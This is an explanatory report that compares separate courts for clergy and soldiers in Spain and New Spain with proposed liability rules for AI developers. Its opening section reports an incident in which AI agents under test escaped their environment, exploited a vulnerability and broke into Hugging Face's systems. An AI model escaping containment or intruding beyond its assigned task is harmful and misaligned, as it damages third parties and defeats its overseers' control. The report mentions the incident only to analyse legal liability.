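# Separate courts for clergy and soldiers, compared with separate liability rules for AI developers and AI systems

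## Separate courts, separate rules and immunity

A *fuero*, in the law of Spain and its empire, was the right of a class of people to have their cases heard by judges from their own group, often under separate rules. The *fuero eclesiástico* sent clergy to church judges. The *fuero militar* sent soldiers to military judges, and at its widest it covered even disputes unrelated to their service. England had a loosely similar privilege, benefit of clergy, which spared clerics, and later many laymen, the death penalty for many felonies. Nineteenth-century legislatures abolished most of these privileges. Lawmakers and scholars now argue over whether the companies that build AI models, or AI systems themselves, should have their own liability rules, tribunals or legal status. All of these are carve-outs, meaning rules that remove a class of people, firms or things from ordinary liability or from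 the ordinary courts, which try everyone who has no special privilege.

On 23 September 1790 Fray Jacinto José de Miranda, a Mercedarian friar in Mexico City, killed his superior and wounded the master of novices. The royal prosecutors wanted the Church to strip him of his clerical status and hand him over for punishment, but the archbishop resisted. Connaughton (2015) recounts in *Reforma judicial en España y Nueva España* that the high court in Mexico City found that the archbishop had overstepped his powers, but the king told the court in October 1796 that it was wrong. Six years after the killing, the dispute was still about who could hear the case. Miranda's victims were churchmen, but a priest who killed a layman could claim the same protection. The prosecutors in Mexico relied on such a case from Spain, in which a friar stabbed a nineteen-year-old woman to death at a church door in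 Sanlúcar de Barrameda in 1774.

In July 2026, AI models being tested by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their closed environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend. In an August letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) described how the agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools) had exploited a software vulnerability to reach the internet and then spent days on the intrusion. The broadcaster KQED explained that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to break into another company.

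No special tribunal exists for a case like this, so a company in Hugging Face's position would seek compensation in the ordinary courts. It would have to sue OpenAI rather than the agent, because the agent lacks legal personhood, which is the capacity to hold rights, owe duties, own assets and be sued in one's own name. In Mexico the dispute was over which court should judge the case. Here the court is fairly clear, and the open questions are what care OpenAI owed and whether a model's choice of target affects OpenAI's liability. No published work appears to compare the fueros with AI liability at length, and the comparison here is this report's own, not that of the historians it cites.

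### Privilege in a society of orders

López Medina (2020), in *Fuero competente (DCH)*, traces the word *fuero* to the Latin *forum*, a marketplace, and shows that Spanish jurists used it for both a court and the public power to decide a dispute. It could also mean a body of law, such as a town's charter. The relevant sense for clergy and soldiers is the privilege of a class.

Such a privilege was normal at the time. Chance and Taylor (2009), in *Estate and Class in a Colonial City*, follow the sociologist Gerhard Lenski in defining an estate as a part of the population whose distinctive rights and duties are set by law. New Spain, the colony that became Mexico, was a society of estates. According to Rubial García (2017), in *Un caso criminal de oficio de la justicia eclesiástica*, crown and Church had held since the Middle Ages that God instituted three unchanging orders of clergy, nobles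 and peasants, and the state protected the upper ones with special laws, fueros and tax exemptions. New Spain also had corporations, including guilds, confraternities, town councils, the university and the merchants' *consulado*. The historian Lyle McAlister's *Social Structure and Social Change in New Spain* adds the army and the *mesta*, the sheep owners' association, to the bodies with a special legal status. People pressed their claims on the state through a corporation, and anyone who belonged to none was outside the social order.

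Some groups with legal privileges had little power. López Medina defines privileges as laws that favour a person or a group, and the groups with a privileged court included the "miserable", people legally considered too weak to fend for themselves. The Indians of New Spain paid no tithe or sales tax, were outside the Inquisition's jurisdiction and had a special tribunal, but Rubial García calls their actual condition deplorable.

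Even the royal courts considered who the offender was, so priests and soldiers were not escaping a general law that applied equally to everyone else. Connaughton quotes the legal historian Francisco Tomás y Valiente as saying that social condition was an essential element in setting the penalty. By the late eighteenth century, some of the crown's own jurists had begun to find this indefensible. Juan Meléndez Valdés complained in 1791 of exemptions and fueros that one stumbled over at every step and that broke society into little sections. His complaint assumed that the law should treat the public as a single body, which was a fairly new idea.

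The clergy's court was much older than the soldiers'. Some Visigothic laws already let Christians choose between a bishop and a secular judge. López Medina finds the first explicit recognition of the clergy's privilege in Spanish law in the *Partidas*, the thirteenth-century Castilian code, which followed the canon law of the Third Lateran Council. The soldiers' fuero dates mostly from the early modern period. Andújar Castillo (1996), in *El fuero militar en el siglo XVIII*, reports that the first grant an eighteenth-century authority on military courts could identify was from June 1551, although it consolidated earlier ones. He sees the fuero partly as compensation. The crown asked men to risk their lives and gave them a distinct legal status along with a salary, and this status was the only privilege available to a common soldier.

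### What a carve-out may change

Andújar Castillo also warns that in the eighteenth century *fuero militar* meant not only a separate court but also a series of tax and personal exemptions. Such bundles are hard to compare because a carve-out can change any of four things: who judges, which rules the judge applies, what penalty or payment follows, and who decides whether a case falls inside the carve-out. The clergy's fuero was one of the few that changed all four. Church judges heard the case, applied canon law, could not impose punishments that shed blood, and had a large say in whether the accused could keep his privilege.

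From here on, immunity means a rule under which no court can hold the protected party liable for the harm in question. A separate court, by contrast, gives the injured person a different judge. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a young woman could not sue the Indiana judge who had approved her sterilization when she was fifteen, because American judges are immune from damages for their judicial acts. Churchmen used the word more broadly. *Inmunidad eclesiástica (DCH)* (González, 2020) defines ecclesiastical immunity as protection for the persons and goods of the Church against both rulers and private people. A priest with this immunity could still be judged by his bishop.

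Contemporaries disagreed about whether that judge punished anybody. Royal lawyers in New Spain spoke of impunity. The bishop of Puebla, Salvador Biempica, answered in 1799 that the Church had never wanted impunity for its subjects, and he made the same charge against royal justice. In nine years as bishop, he had counted some 300 homicides and not one execution. He was an interested party, but his figure is a useful check on the royal lawyers' case, because lenient church courts look less scandalous if the royal courts were not severe in practice.

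A specialist court need not favour any class. London's Commercial Court has judges with experience of shipping, insurance and banking, and it hears such cases for anyone, whether a widow with an insurance claim or an underwriter. Special rules need not favour the class they cover either. Strict liability, which ordinary courts apply, burdens that class by making a party pay for harm whether or not it took reasonable care. By the end of the Middle Ages in England, a royal court tried and convicted a defendant who claimed benefit of clergy under the ordinary law of felony, and the privilege changed only the penalty.

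The power to decide which cases qualify for separate treatment is easy to overlook, but it may matter most. A law that reached New Spain in 1795 took the fuero away from clergy who committed an "atrocious" crime, and it had church and royal judges classify the crime together. Both sides had an interest in how the word was read. Church authorities, Connaughton writes, resisted calling any crime atrocious. In 1799 royal lawyers demanded the death penalty for a parish priest who had locked up a local official, arguing that this was treason. They usually challenged church judges through the *recurso de fuerza*, an appeal to the royal courts claiming that a judge had exceeded or abused his powers, but in this case the appeal failed. A modern law that protects AI developers who follow a safety standard leaves room for similar disputes, since somebody has to decide whether they followed it.

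### Jurisdiction by person and by subject

A court may have power over a case because of who the party is (jurisdiction by person) or what the case is about (jurisdiction by subject). Church courts in the Spanish world had both kinds of power. If a tailor sued a priest over an unpaid bill, the case went to a church judge because the defendant was a priest. A dispute between a layman and his wife over the validity of their marriage also went to a church judge, because marriage was a church matter. The subject could also put a case outside the church courts. López Medina notes that disputes about feudal holdings belonged to the secular judge even when both parties were clerics.

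Jurisdiction by subject could conflict with jurisdiction by person. The Inquisition had charge of offences against the faith, but the crown forbade it to try baptized Indians, so bishops heard their cases instead. A cleric and a layman who committed a crime together went to separate courts, unless it was a church offence. If they owed a debt together and a judge could not divide the suit, both went before the church court, on the reasoning that the worthier party should draw the less worthy along. The layman then lost his own judge because of the cleric's privilege. The cleric could not prevent this by agreeing to a secular court, because the privilege belonged to the clergy as a body and no individual could waive it.

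The practical difference matters when the same party has an unrelated dispute. Salamanca's university court had very wide jurisdiction over students, including in matters unrelated to their studies, while the university rectors in Mexico City and Lima heard only cases connected with studies. By this test, a rule about harm from AI models is mostly jurisdiction by subject, even if only developers benefit from it, because it would not help an AI company sued for unpaid rent. A rule that sent every suit against an AI company to a special tribunal would be much closer to the old fueros.

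Jurisdiction by person also differed from a commercial court in that the judge was usually the defendant's own superior. Officers tried the soldiers under their command, and bishops tried the priests they governed. López Medina presents this as a practical arrangement, and it was practical for the army and the Church, because whoever was responsible for discipline also did the judging. But an outsider with a grievance against a soldier had to bring it to that soldier's commander.

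### The terms of modern liability

Developers and deployers come up often in the AI debate. A developer builds a model, and a deployer puts it to use, as when a hospital runs a company's model to sort its patients' messages. OpenAI was both in July 2026, since it had built the models and was running them.

Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidental harm, people are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist is liable if he was looking at his phone, but not if he was watching the road and could not have stopped. Strict liability applies regardless of care, so a tiger's owner must pay for a mauling however good the cage was. In a negligence suit over the Hugging Face intrusion, the parties would argue about how well OpenAI had sealed its test environment. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would need to prove only that the agent did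 the damage and what it cost.

A safe harbor protects those who meet stated conditions. American copyright law, for example, shields a website from damages over what its users upload if the site meets conditions such as promptly removing infringing material when notified. The conditions may come from a statute or from a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its own members. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does this for American brokerage firms and fines those that break its rules. A no-fault fund pays injured people without proof of fault, usually in place of a lawsuit. New Zealand has run one for accidents since 1974 and bars most suits for compensation in return.

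Preemption is the overriding of US state law by federal law. Often it only determines which government makes the rules, but because most American law on accidental harm is state law, it may also leave an injured person with no legal claim. When a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery, he sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, under New York law. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal approval of the device blocked his claims, and the federal statute gave him no claim for damages to replace them.

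## The clergy's court in Castile and New Spain

Spanish jurists never agreed on where the clergy's privilege came from. If it came from God, as many canon lawyers held, a king could not reduce it without the pope, but if earlier kings had granted it, a later king presumably could. The *Siete Partidas* supports the royal origin, attributing the exemptions to emperors, kings and other lords who granted them out of reverence for the Church. The cathedral chapter of Puebla, the senior priests who ran the cathedral, quoted this passage to Charles IV in 1799. As Connaughton recounts, the chapter accepted that the exemptions were royal gifts, but argued that such a gift was irrevocable, or better still a contract, since the clergy had provided services in return. In a brief of November 1793, royal lawyers in Mexico City had called the claim of divine origin insubordination.

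### What the privilege covered

Manuel Abad y Queipo, later bishop-elect of Michoacán, wrote *Representación sobre la inmunidad personal del clero, reducida por las leyes* (2007) in the late 1790s as a petition to the king on behalf of the diocese's bishop and cathedral chapter. The petition, reprinted in a modern collection, divides the Church's immunities into local, real and personal. Local immunity protected church buildings and the people who took refuge in them, and real immunity protected church property. Personal immunity belonged to the clergy themselves. Besides the fuero, it included freedom from taxes, personal service and public burdens, the bishops' authority over many matters that were not strictly spiritual, and the clergy's rank as one of the three estates of the realm.

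The church courts handled much civil business besides suits against priests. Madigan's *Law, Society, and Justice in Colonial Mexico City* (2013) describes how the archbishop of Mexico, the senior church judge, delegated his work to three central courts. One was for Spaniards, another was for Indians and "Chinos" (people of Asian origin), and the third dealt with wills, charitable works and chaplaincies, which were endowments that paid a priest to say masses. A family disputing a grandfather's endowment might spend years before a church judge without accusing any cleric of wrongdoing.

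The clergy's court had a royal counterpart in criminal matters, the Real Sala del Crimen, which was the criminal chamber of the royal high court (the Audiencia). Its offices were a few blocks from the archbishop's palace, and the judges of the two courts knew one another, often for decades.

### From arrest to handover

Suppose a priest in Mexico City killed a man in 1780, before the crown changed the rules. Royal constables might well catch him first, but the Church would claim him as its prisoner. Bishops resented seeing a priest in a royal jail at all. Bishop Biempica of Puebla complained that it made the priest suffer all the effects of losing the fuero before he had lost it.

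The case then belonged to the bishop's judge, usually an official called the *provisor*, who gathered the evidence. For most offences, the case also ended in his court. He could exile the priest, ship him to Spain or remove him from his post.

A cleric's murder case could pass to the royal court only if the church authorities allowed it. They had to accept that the crime was "atrocious", a word that no law defined, and canon lawyers also wanted proof that the culprit was incorrigible. The bishop then had to degrade him, formally stripping him of his clerical status and with it his personal immunity. After that, the Church handed him over to the royal court, which could sentence him to death. Church judges could not do so themselves because they were barred from imposing punishments that shed blood. Royal lawyers complained that church judges obstructed each of these steps by dwelling on mitigating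 circumstances, delaying the degradation, or keeping the prisoner.

When a church judge refused to call the crime atrocious, to degrade the priest or to surrender him, the prosecutor's remedy was the *recurso de fuerza*, a claim that the refusal did violence (*fuerza*) to the proper course of justice. The Audiencia decided these claims. It did not always side with the crown's own lawyers, and the king could overrule it, as he did in the Miranda case.

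Clerics used this appeal too. According to *El ejercicio de poder en la Audiencia de Nueva Galicia* (Gamiño Estrada, 2017), it rested on the king's duty to protect all his vassals, so a friar could bring one against an abusive superior just as a layman could against a bishop. In these disputes the Church could use excommunication, which took effect at once. In July 1800 Rafael Ortiz de la Torre, a royal official in Sinaloa, learned that a notice on the door of the church at Mocorito declared him excommunicated. The bishop of Sonora held that he had violated the church's immunity by removing a woman who had taken refuge in the priest's house. The townspeople were forbidden to greet him or sell him food, and the priest cursed him from the altar while an assistant in the pulpit put out candles. Ortiz asked a neighbouring official for between 25 and 50 men to defend the royal jurisdiction, but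 the official refused because he was expecting an English invasion. Ortiz's side brought a recurso de fuerza before the Audiencia of Nueva Galicia, but the conflict lasted until 1806.

The king could also bypass the whole procedure by using his *potestad económica*, a discretionary power that jurists likened to a father's authority over his household, to banish a troublesome cleric and seize his church income. Churchmen objected to this much less than to a trial in a royal court, because it left the principle of immunity intact. The Puebla chapter even recommended it to Charles IV as a reason to leave the fuero unchanged. The power also suited the crown, although using it did not establish that a priest who killed somebody should answer for it like anyone else.

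### Reform from 1735 to 1795

The crown made its first serious attempt to shorten this process by appealing to Rome. In 1735, during the talks that led to the concordat of 1737 between Spain and the papacy, Spanish negotiators asked for a remedy against clerics involved in atrocious crimes and suggested a special tribunal for such cases. Pope Clement XII answered with a brief of 14 November 1737, under which clerics who committed homicide lost the fuero. The Spanish clergy resisted, apparently with success, because royal lawyers were still arguing the same point sixty years later.

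The crown next tried legislation. In 1792 it approved a New Code of laws for its American territories, and it put part of the code into force in New Spain through an order of 25 October 1795. The order arose from a 1789 case in which a lay brother from Michoacán raped a girl in Guadalajara. It set a general rule that if the church and royal judges agreed a crime was atrocious, the royal court alone tried the cleric.

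The procedure still needed the Church's cooperation at the start, and it still lacked a definition of "atrocious". The canons of the Puebla chapter objected that leaving the word to the opinion of judges was dangerous in any criminal matter. They predicted that each crime would lead to a lawsuit between the two jurisdictions, an appeal to the Audiencia and a final appeal to the king. They also complained that nobody had formally sent them the new laws. Abad y Queipo was in the same position. He knew two of the relevant laws only from references in a third, so he could write only that one "seems" to set up the joint procedure and that the other seems to give treason by clerics to the royal judge alone.

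Judging by the next few years, the canons were right about the lawsuits. *Examen de libros* (Lira González, 1969), a review of Nancy Farriss's history of crown and clergy in colonial Mexico, reports her finding that custom and deliberate resistance created more obstacles than the reform could overcome, and that the complications made it unworkable.

### Three cases from the royal lawyers' files

Much of what historians know about these disputes comes from files that one side compiled. The main one Connaughton uses is a 343-leaf manuscript in Mexico's national library, which royal lawyers seem to have put into its present form in mid-1812. It covers cases in Spain and New Spain from 1714 onwards. Its compilers wanted to prosecute clerics and to show that church courts had been lenient, so they picked cases that served as precedents or grievances. Nobody can work out from it how often priests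 committed serious crimes or how often church judges punished them properly, but it is much better evidence of how a contested case could go.

The lawyers repeatedly cited one precedent, a killing at Sanlúcar de Barrameda in 1774. Fray Pablo de San Benito, a Carmelite, stabbed María Luisa Tasara five times in front of her mother. Under questioning he justified the killing by saying that she had refused to let him go on visiting her at home and that he valued his honour as highly as his life. The Council of Castile, the crown's highest court and advisory body, had a civil judge conduct the trial. Salvador Daza Palacios and María Regla Prieto Corbalán, the historians who have studied the case most closely, call this the first time in Spanish legal history that a secular judge proceeded against a cleric whom the fuero protected. Charles III then forbade the judge to pass sentence. Against the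 wishes of the entire Council, he closed the case himself and banished the friar to Puerto Rico for life. Fray Pablo lost the right to act as a priest but was never degraded. The two historians believe that no cleric had ever received so harsh a sentence. If they are right, the royal lawyers had a point about impunity, although in this case the king himself spared the killer.

The Miranda case in Mexico City shows how disputes over clerical immunity caused the delay. By March 1791, six months after the killing, the prosecutor was arguing that clerics, like laymen, were the king's vassals. In November 1793 the royal side went much further, claiming that a cleric lost his immunity the moment he committed an atrocious crime. On this theory degradation was unnecessary, and joint classification under the New Code was only a courtesy that pious monarchs extended to the Church. The king's order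 of October 1796 rejected the theory. It distinguished taking cognizance of a case (*conocer*) from proceeding in it (*proceder*), and upheld the Church's right to take cognizance up to the point of degradation.

In 1799 the prosecutors wanted to execute Manuel Arenas, the parish priest of Quimixtlán, for locking up an official. He fell seriously ill in the royal jail, and the authorities released him because of his health and in deference to church jurisdiction. The prosecutors brought two similar cases from the same diocese. Ángel del Pozo had run off with the wife of a royal official and resisted arrest with a weapon in 1796, and Vicente Zapata had whipped his own brother, a jailer and some drunken prisoners in 1797. The Church refused to join in classifying any of these crimes, and the Audiencia rejected the prosecutors' appeal in each case. Bishop Biempica remarked that the royal court,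 determined to find atrocious crimes among his clergy, had come up with only these "three miserable excesses". He was understating the crimes, particularly the armed resistance. Even so, the crown had justified its new rule by citing rape and murder, and its lawyers in Puebla were soon using it against priests who had annoyed royal officials.

### Critics and defenders

Critics of privilege in Spain were often more cautious about the clergy than about anyone else. Manuel de Lardizábal, a jurist who published a treatise on punishment in 1782, asked whether society did not have the same right to protection from a noble's crimes as from a commoner's. On the clergy, however, he went no further than the king's power to banish disobedient priests, and Connaughton finds that he avoided the deeper implications. Bishop Biempica could even cite him in favour of leniency.

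In 1791 Meléndez Valdés complained that fueros had broken society into little sections, but he was more concerned with their effect on the courts. He wrote that disputes over jurisdiction delayed the law's execution and discredited its ministers, and that the law codes had become an arsenal where everyone could find weapons to suit his own claims. The later quarrels in Puebla and Mexico City fit this description well, since both sides quoted the *Partidas* and the crown's own legal authorities.

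Abad y Queipo's reply was the most systematic. He first argued that immunity was owed to the Church. Every people in history had honoured its priests, he wrote, and God had fixed the privileges of the priesthood in the Old Testament. Christ had made no express law about them, but it followed from the Gospel that Christian priests should not be worse off than their predecessors. His secular argument was that a state owes its members a return in proportion to their services, and that the distinctions of judges, soldiers, nobles and priests are all legitimate returns of this kind. He wrote that the clergy had tamed the barbarian invaders, preserved some learning through the Dark Ages and helped to end serfdom in Europe, and that they still taught people to obey the law and pay their taxes. He conceded that the king had absolute power to decide how far the immunities should extend, and asked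 only that he use it justly.

This history leaves open why the clergy's compensation had to be a court. An income or a tax exemption would also have compensated them, without giving a victim's family a judge from the killer's own profession. Abad y Queipo argued that clergy and nobility were the two columns that held up the throne. Since the Visigothic kings, he said, they had secured the people's obedience and mediated between the people and the crown. They could do this only while the public respected them, and respect depended on visible privileges. He gave the example of a minister whose reception room cannot hold all his courtiers, and who sits alone the day after his fall. He also quoted the French political philosopher Montesquieu, who warned that a monarchy which abolishes the prerogatives of lords, clergy and nobles will soon become a popular state. The warning had some force because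 the French had recently executed their king. But the argument supports a privileged clergy in general, and offers little reason why a priest who had murdered someone should keep the privilege. One could as easily argue that public trials of such priests would have protected the reputation of the rest.

Finally, he claimed that the immunities had already shrunk as far as the public good required. He admitted that clergy and nobles had once abused their privileges but insisted that they no longer did. The crown had already narrowed church asylum so that the only killers who could benefit were those who had acted by mistake or in self-defence. The nobility had lost 242,205 members, nearly half its number, between 1769 and 1787. The crown had also concluded that it had cut the soldiers' fuero too far, and had extended it again in 1793. The clergy resented this because the same king reduced their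 own fuero two years later. Biempica, too, protested that the military fuero was no greater than the ecclesiastical one.

Neither side had the figures to establish whether the abuse had really ended. The prosecutors relied on selected scandals, and Biempica on his count of homicides without executions. He added that 8,110 wounded people had entered Puebla's royal hospital in ten years and 455 of them had died. He apparently meant to raise the question of who had stabbed them.

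### What the court records add

Madigan studied court records from more than a hundred trials for consensual sexual offences in Mexico City between 1770 and 1800, and found much less hostility than the lawyers' briefs would suggest. Adultery, living together outside marriage and broken promises of marriage counted as crimes once they caused public scandal, and both church and royal courts could try them. A royal list from 1778–79 records 179 men whom the Real Sala sent to forced labour at coastal forts over fourteen months. Of these, 58 had committed consensual sexual offences, nearly as many as the 61 thieves and twice as many as the 29 killers. The same kinds of offences accounted for six of the nine full criminal trials in the archbishop's court in 1784.

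The two courts shared this work with little conflict. In 1785 the archbishop's judge asked the Real Sala for help catching José López with María Thenorio, whom both courts had already ordered him to leave alone. The Real Sala sent a constable, who saw the pair through the window, sitting on her bed, and arrested them. Two years later a royal decree reserved fines, jail and corporal punishment in such cases to royal judges and left church judges with spiritual penalties. The courts continued to cooperate after the decree. In 1788 an Indian governor named Juan de Miguel came before both for adultery and drunkenness. The church judge prescribed confession and six months of rosaries, and the royal court sent him to work on the fortifications at Veracruz.

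Church and royal officials did clash over killings. After José Francisco Herrera stabbed a workmate to death and claimed asylum in a church, the archbishop's judge and the royal prosecutor, Eusebio Ventura Beleña, argued for months over whether he was entitled to it. The church judge demanded that the Real Sala suspend the trial, but the court went ahead. It hanged Herrera in April 1780, eighteen months after the case began, and displayed his right hand on a pike. Ventura Beleña was able to work with the archbishop's court when no life was at stake, and in 1785 he was one of the royal judges who lent the Church a constable.

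This evidence bears on the charge of impunity only indirectly. Herrera, López and de Miguel were all laymen, and the Herrera dispute concerned the immunity of church buildings, not the clergy's right to their own judges. Cooperation in punishing lay adulterers does not prove that church judges were strict with priests. More directly, Madigan found that the archbishop's court held seven full trials for illicit sex between 1797 and 1800, five of them of priests, so it did prosecute its own for some offences. He also found only one execution, Herrera's, among the hundreds of serious cases he examined in royal and church courts together. Royal judges regularly replaced the death penalty with labour, whipping or exile. This independently supports Biempica's complaint that the crown's lawyers were demanding punishments for priests that their own courts seldom imposed on laymen. A victim's family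 could still object that the killer's colleagues had charge of the case.

### The insurgent priests

The war of independence brought the quick punishment of priests that prosecutors had failed to secure in peacetime. In September 1810 Miguel Hidalgo, the parish priest of Dolores, began the revolt that led to Mexican independence, and hundreds of clerics joined. Farriss's list for 1808 to 1820, as Lira González reports it, has 244 secular priests and 157 members of religious orders. Royal forces captured Hidalgo in March 1811. Churchmen degraded him on 29 July, and a firing squad shot him the next day. The authorities still followed the old sequence of degradation and handover, but it took four months, while the Miranda case had taken six years to produce a ruling on jurisdiction.

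On 25 June 1812 the authorities in New Spain dropped even that requirement and abolished the fuero for priests captured as insurgents. The lawyers' compilation of old murder cases dates from the same weeks. The authorities now used arguments that the lawyers had developed against a jealous Carmelite and a violent Mercedarian to justify executing political enemies. Some clergy protested, but church authorities largely gave way. The recurso de fuerza lost its purpose in such cases because nobody was left to appeal against.

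In Spain, the parliament at Cádiz had adopted the constitution of 1812 amid speeches in favour of one law for everyone. Agustín Argüelles, who introduced the text, blamed privileged fueros for much of what was wrong with Spanish justice, but accepted that the clergy and the army would keep theirs for the time being. So in 1812 a priest who stole or brawled was still tried in the clergy's own court, while a priest who took up arms against the king could be executed by firing squad without any bishop's consent. Lira González writes that people in New Spain would not tolerate these executions and that they strengthened opposition to the regime. The governments of independent Mexico nevertheless used the same legal arguments in the 1820s and 1830s, with the clergy's fuero still formally in force, to condemn to death priests who plotted against independence.

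## Who counted as a cleric or a soldier

The lawyers in Mexico City agreed that Jacinto de Miranda was a friar and argued only about what that status protected him from. In many other cases the status itself was in doubt, because a privilege reserved for a class of people gives outsiders a reason to join the class or claim they already belong. Someone then has to decide who belongs, using evidence such as a name on a muster roll, a shaved crown or an ability to read Latin. The soldiers' fuero in the Spanish empire and benefit of clergy in England both came to cover a great many people who were neither professional soldiers nor priests.

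### What the fuero militar covered

*The Evolution of Military Justice in Late Colonial Guatemala, 1762-1821* (Gómez 2007) describes the case of José Ruiz, a weaver. On the night of 2 August 1787 a magistrate in Guatemala City stopped him and found a knife on him, which a royal decree prohibited. Asked for his racial status, Ruiz answered, "I could be mulatto, or even the devil", and said he was sure only that he was a soldier. The magistrate ignored the claim and ordered him to pay the costs of the proceedings. The crown's attorney asked the Dragoon Regiment for Ruiz's enlistment record and, after receiving it, released him to the army. The army's law judge (the *auditor de guerra*) sentenced him to fifteen days in the regimental brig. Under the army's own rules a soldier who openly resisted a magistrate lost the fuero, so Ruiz should probably have stayed in the public jail.

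The crown had been trying to limit the privilege since early in the century. In October 1714 it revoked every existing grant and confined the fuero to men serving in the regular forces on army pay, naval officers, and contractors while their contracts ran. Andújar Castillo explains that contractors who bought grain and uniforms for the army had been claiming special status in their dealings with private sellers. An ordinance of 1728 gave only officers ranked captain or above the full right to have their cases heard by a military judge. Common soldiers got lesser protections, so nobody could jail them for debts they had run up while serving, billet troops on them or force them into municipal office. Even officers had to use the ordinary courts for cases involving inheritances, debts to the crown, duels and resistance to the law.

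Historians disagree about whether to speak of one military fuero or several. Andújar Castillo prefers the plural because the terms varied by rank and regiment. Ávila Medina (2015), in *El fuero militar en España y Nueva España (siglos XVI a XVIII)*, replies that each branch of the army had its own judges but all branches shared the same exemptions.

The army code of 1768 extended the privilege to soldiers' households. *El fuero militar frente a la jurisdicción subdelegacional* (Rodríguez Rodríguez, 2023) lists wives, dependent children, widows and domestic servants among those covered, in both civil and criminal cases. A shopkeeper with a claim against a captain's cook might therefore have to bring it before a military judge. Widows kept the privilege until they remarried, daughters until they married and sons until they were sixteen, according to *La aplicación del fuero militar para el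 caso de los milicianos* (Harari, 2013). The code also covered some civilians because of what they had done, which was jurisdiction by subject. Anyone who hid a deserter or bought his uniform answered to the same judges as the deserter.

In New Spain, the part-time militia caused more trouble than the regulars. A regular soldier lived mostly among other soldiers, but a militiaman spent most of his week working as a weaver or a muleteer, and was much more likely to end up in court over a debt or a brawl. Rodríguez Rodríguez, following Lyle McAlister's 1957 book on the fuero in New Spain, notes that militiamen were also more numerous, and that local magistrates resented losing jurisdiction over them. In some units the officers and sergeants had the full fuero, while men in others went to the ordinary courts for everything. The 1801 militia regulations for the Río de la Plata, the viceroyalty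 governed from Buenos Aires, gave the fuero to every militiaman.

Military courts tried some militiamen without applying military law to them. In Buenos Aires in 1818, by then under a revolutionary government, a military prosecutor found that Miguel Maciel, a militiaman, had let a prisoner escape, but refused to apply the military code because Maciel was a citizen and not a veteran. He left the penalty to others, and the army's legal adviser recommended releasing Maciel. Harari found the same distinction in an 1811 desertion case. The prosecutor asked for a firing squad for the one regular soldier, and for four years' service for the corporal and twelve militiamen who had left with him. A military trial could be a considerable advantage for men like these, because they avoided both the ordinary judge and the worst military penalties.

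### The widening of 1793

Charles IV's decree of 9 February 1793 was the largest extension of the fuero in the eighteenth century. According to its preamble, he issued it because the army was short of men. The army had taken 12,000 from the militia in 1770 and held general drafts in 1773, 1775 and 1776, and the king's advisers blamed the shortage on the many exceptions that had reduced soldiers' privileges. The decree gave military judges sole jurisdiction over all civil and criminal cases against soldiers, except disputes over entailed estates and most divisions of inheritances. An ordinary judge could still arrest a soldier but had to send the file to the army.

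Andújar Castillo points out that widening the court privilege to attract recruits cost the treasury nothing. It does not seem to have worked. Recruitment remained a problem, which he attributes to the soldiers' miserable pay and living conditions. Ordinary judges did not fully comply with the wider privilege, and in 1799 the king had to repeat his orders.

Viceroy Vértiz in Buenos Aires had warned the minister José de Gálvez that if nearly every man in a province enlisted, the ordinary courts would have no authority left. Another official, Pedro Cañete, predicted that artisans would abandon their trades to walk about armed and pick quarrels. Diego de Velasco, a militia colonel, answered that nobody could expect work without reward, and that a town's safety mattered more than any inconvenience the fuero might cause. Harari doubts that the danger was as great as critics claimed, since the penalties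 in the military code were severe, but he accepts that judges were probably lenient with men they lived with and needed to keep.

The best numbers come from Guatemala, where Joaquín Vasco y Bargas, the army's law judge, had notaries count the cases that reached his office between 1789 and June 1794. They found 6,174, of which 272 had been resolved. He had a reason to want a high count, because he was using it to support his request for another 500 pesos a year, which the king refused. Even if the total is inflated, it suggests that claims to military justice were routine, and that anyone in dispute with a soldier might wait a long time for a decision.

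### Evasion or protection

McAlister and María del Carmen Velázquez wrote the pioneering studies of the fuero in New Spain in the 1950s. According to Gómez, they concluded that officers and soldiers used the privilege to escape prosecution in the ordinary courts and made a mockery of justice. McAlister also argued that it placed the army beyond civil authority and prepared the way for the "praetorian" politics of independent Mexico, in which generals installed and overthrew governments.

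In *El fuero militar*, her 1958 review of McAlister's book, Velázquez agreed that Mexican soldiers claimed the fuero to defy an authority, avoid an order or escape punishment. She added that it gave them no incentive to serve the king well. But she doubted that it explained the later coups, and asked whether the officers would have been any more loyal without it.

A case in Rodríguez Rodríguez shows the kind of conduct they had in mind. In March 1821 a village mayor told local landowners to supply materials for burning lime and a peso for the lime burner. One of them, Santiago Candiani, was a retired militia lieutenant with an estate near Oaxaca. He replied that the fuero covered his person and property and that no mayor had jurisdiction over either, even though he was no longer serving and the matter had nothing to do with the army.

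Later historians first challenged the praetorian argument. Gómez reports that Christon Archer found the army of New Spain before 1810 too disorganised to dominate anyone. Leon Campbell, who examined 200 jurisdictional disputes in Peru, found that military courts were much like civil ones and that their judges showed soldiers no compassion for fear of looking weak. Gómez reaches a similar conclusion for Guatemala, where she thinks the military courts applied the law fairly consistently from the 1790s. Still, Archer (1981), in *The Royalist Army in New Spain*, describes the army as a latecomer among the colony's privileged bodies that constantly fought merchants, miners and town councils over its legal powers.

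The other reply is that many militiamen were free men of African descent, whom colonial documents class as *pardos*, *mulatos* or *morenos*, and who faced heavier legal restrictions than most of their neighbours. Vinson (2000), in *Los milicianos pardos y la construcción de la raza*, argues that few colonial institutions gave them as much legal and political strength as the militia. Under the fuero, a military lawyer reviewed a man's case with his value as a soldier in mind, so he could expect less prejudice than in the ordinary courts. Velázquez had already written that pardos used military privileges to defend themselves against a suspicious civil authority.

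The meaning of evasion therefore depended on which judge a soldier was evading. In February 1788 a magistrate in Guatemala gave a militiaman named Pedro Alcántar 25 lashes in public for an affair, without considering his military status. Alcántar left town in shame. According to their sergeant, the men of his company asked why they should sacrifice themselves in the king's service if the fuero did not protect them. The army's law judge excused the magistrate but warned him not to do it again. In a 1780 case, a man with a sword came to a house where his wife had taken refuge from him, and the two militiamen who fought him off were put in the public jail. A lieutenant used the fuero to get them out and to have the husband arrested. McAlister's thesis fits Candiani well but fits these two cases poorly.

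### How militiamen won their privileges

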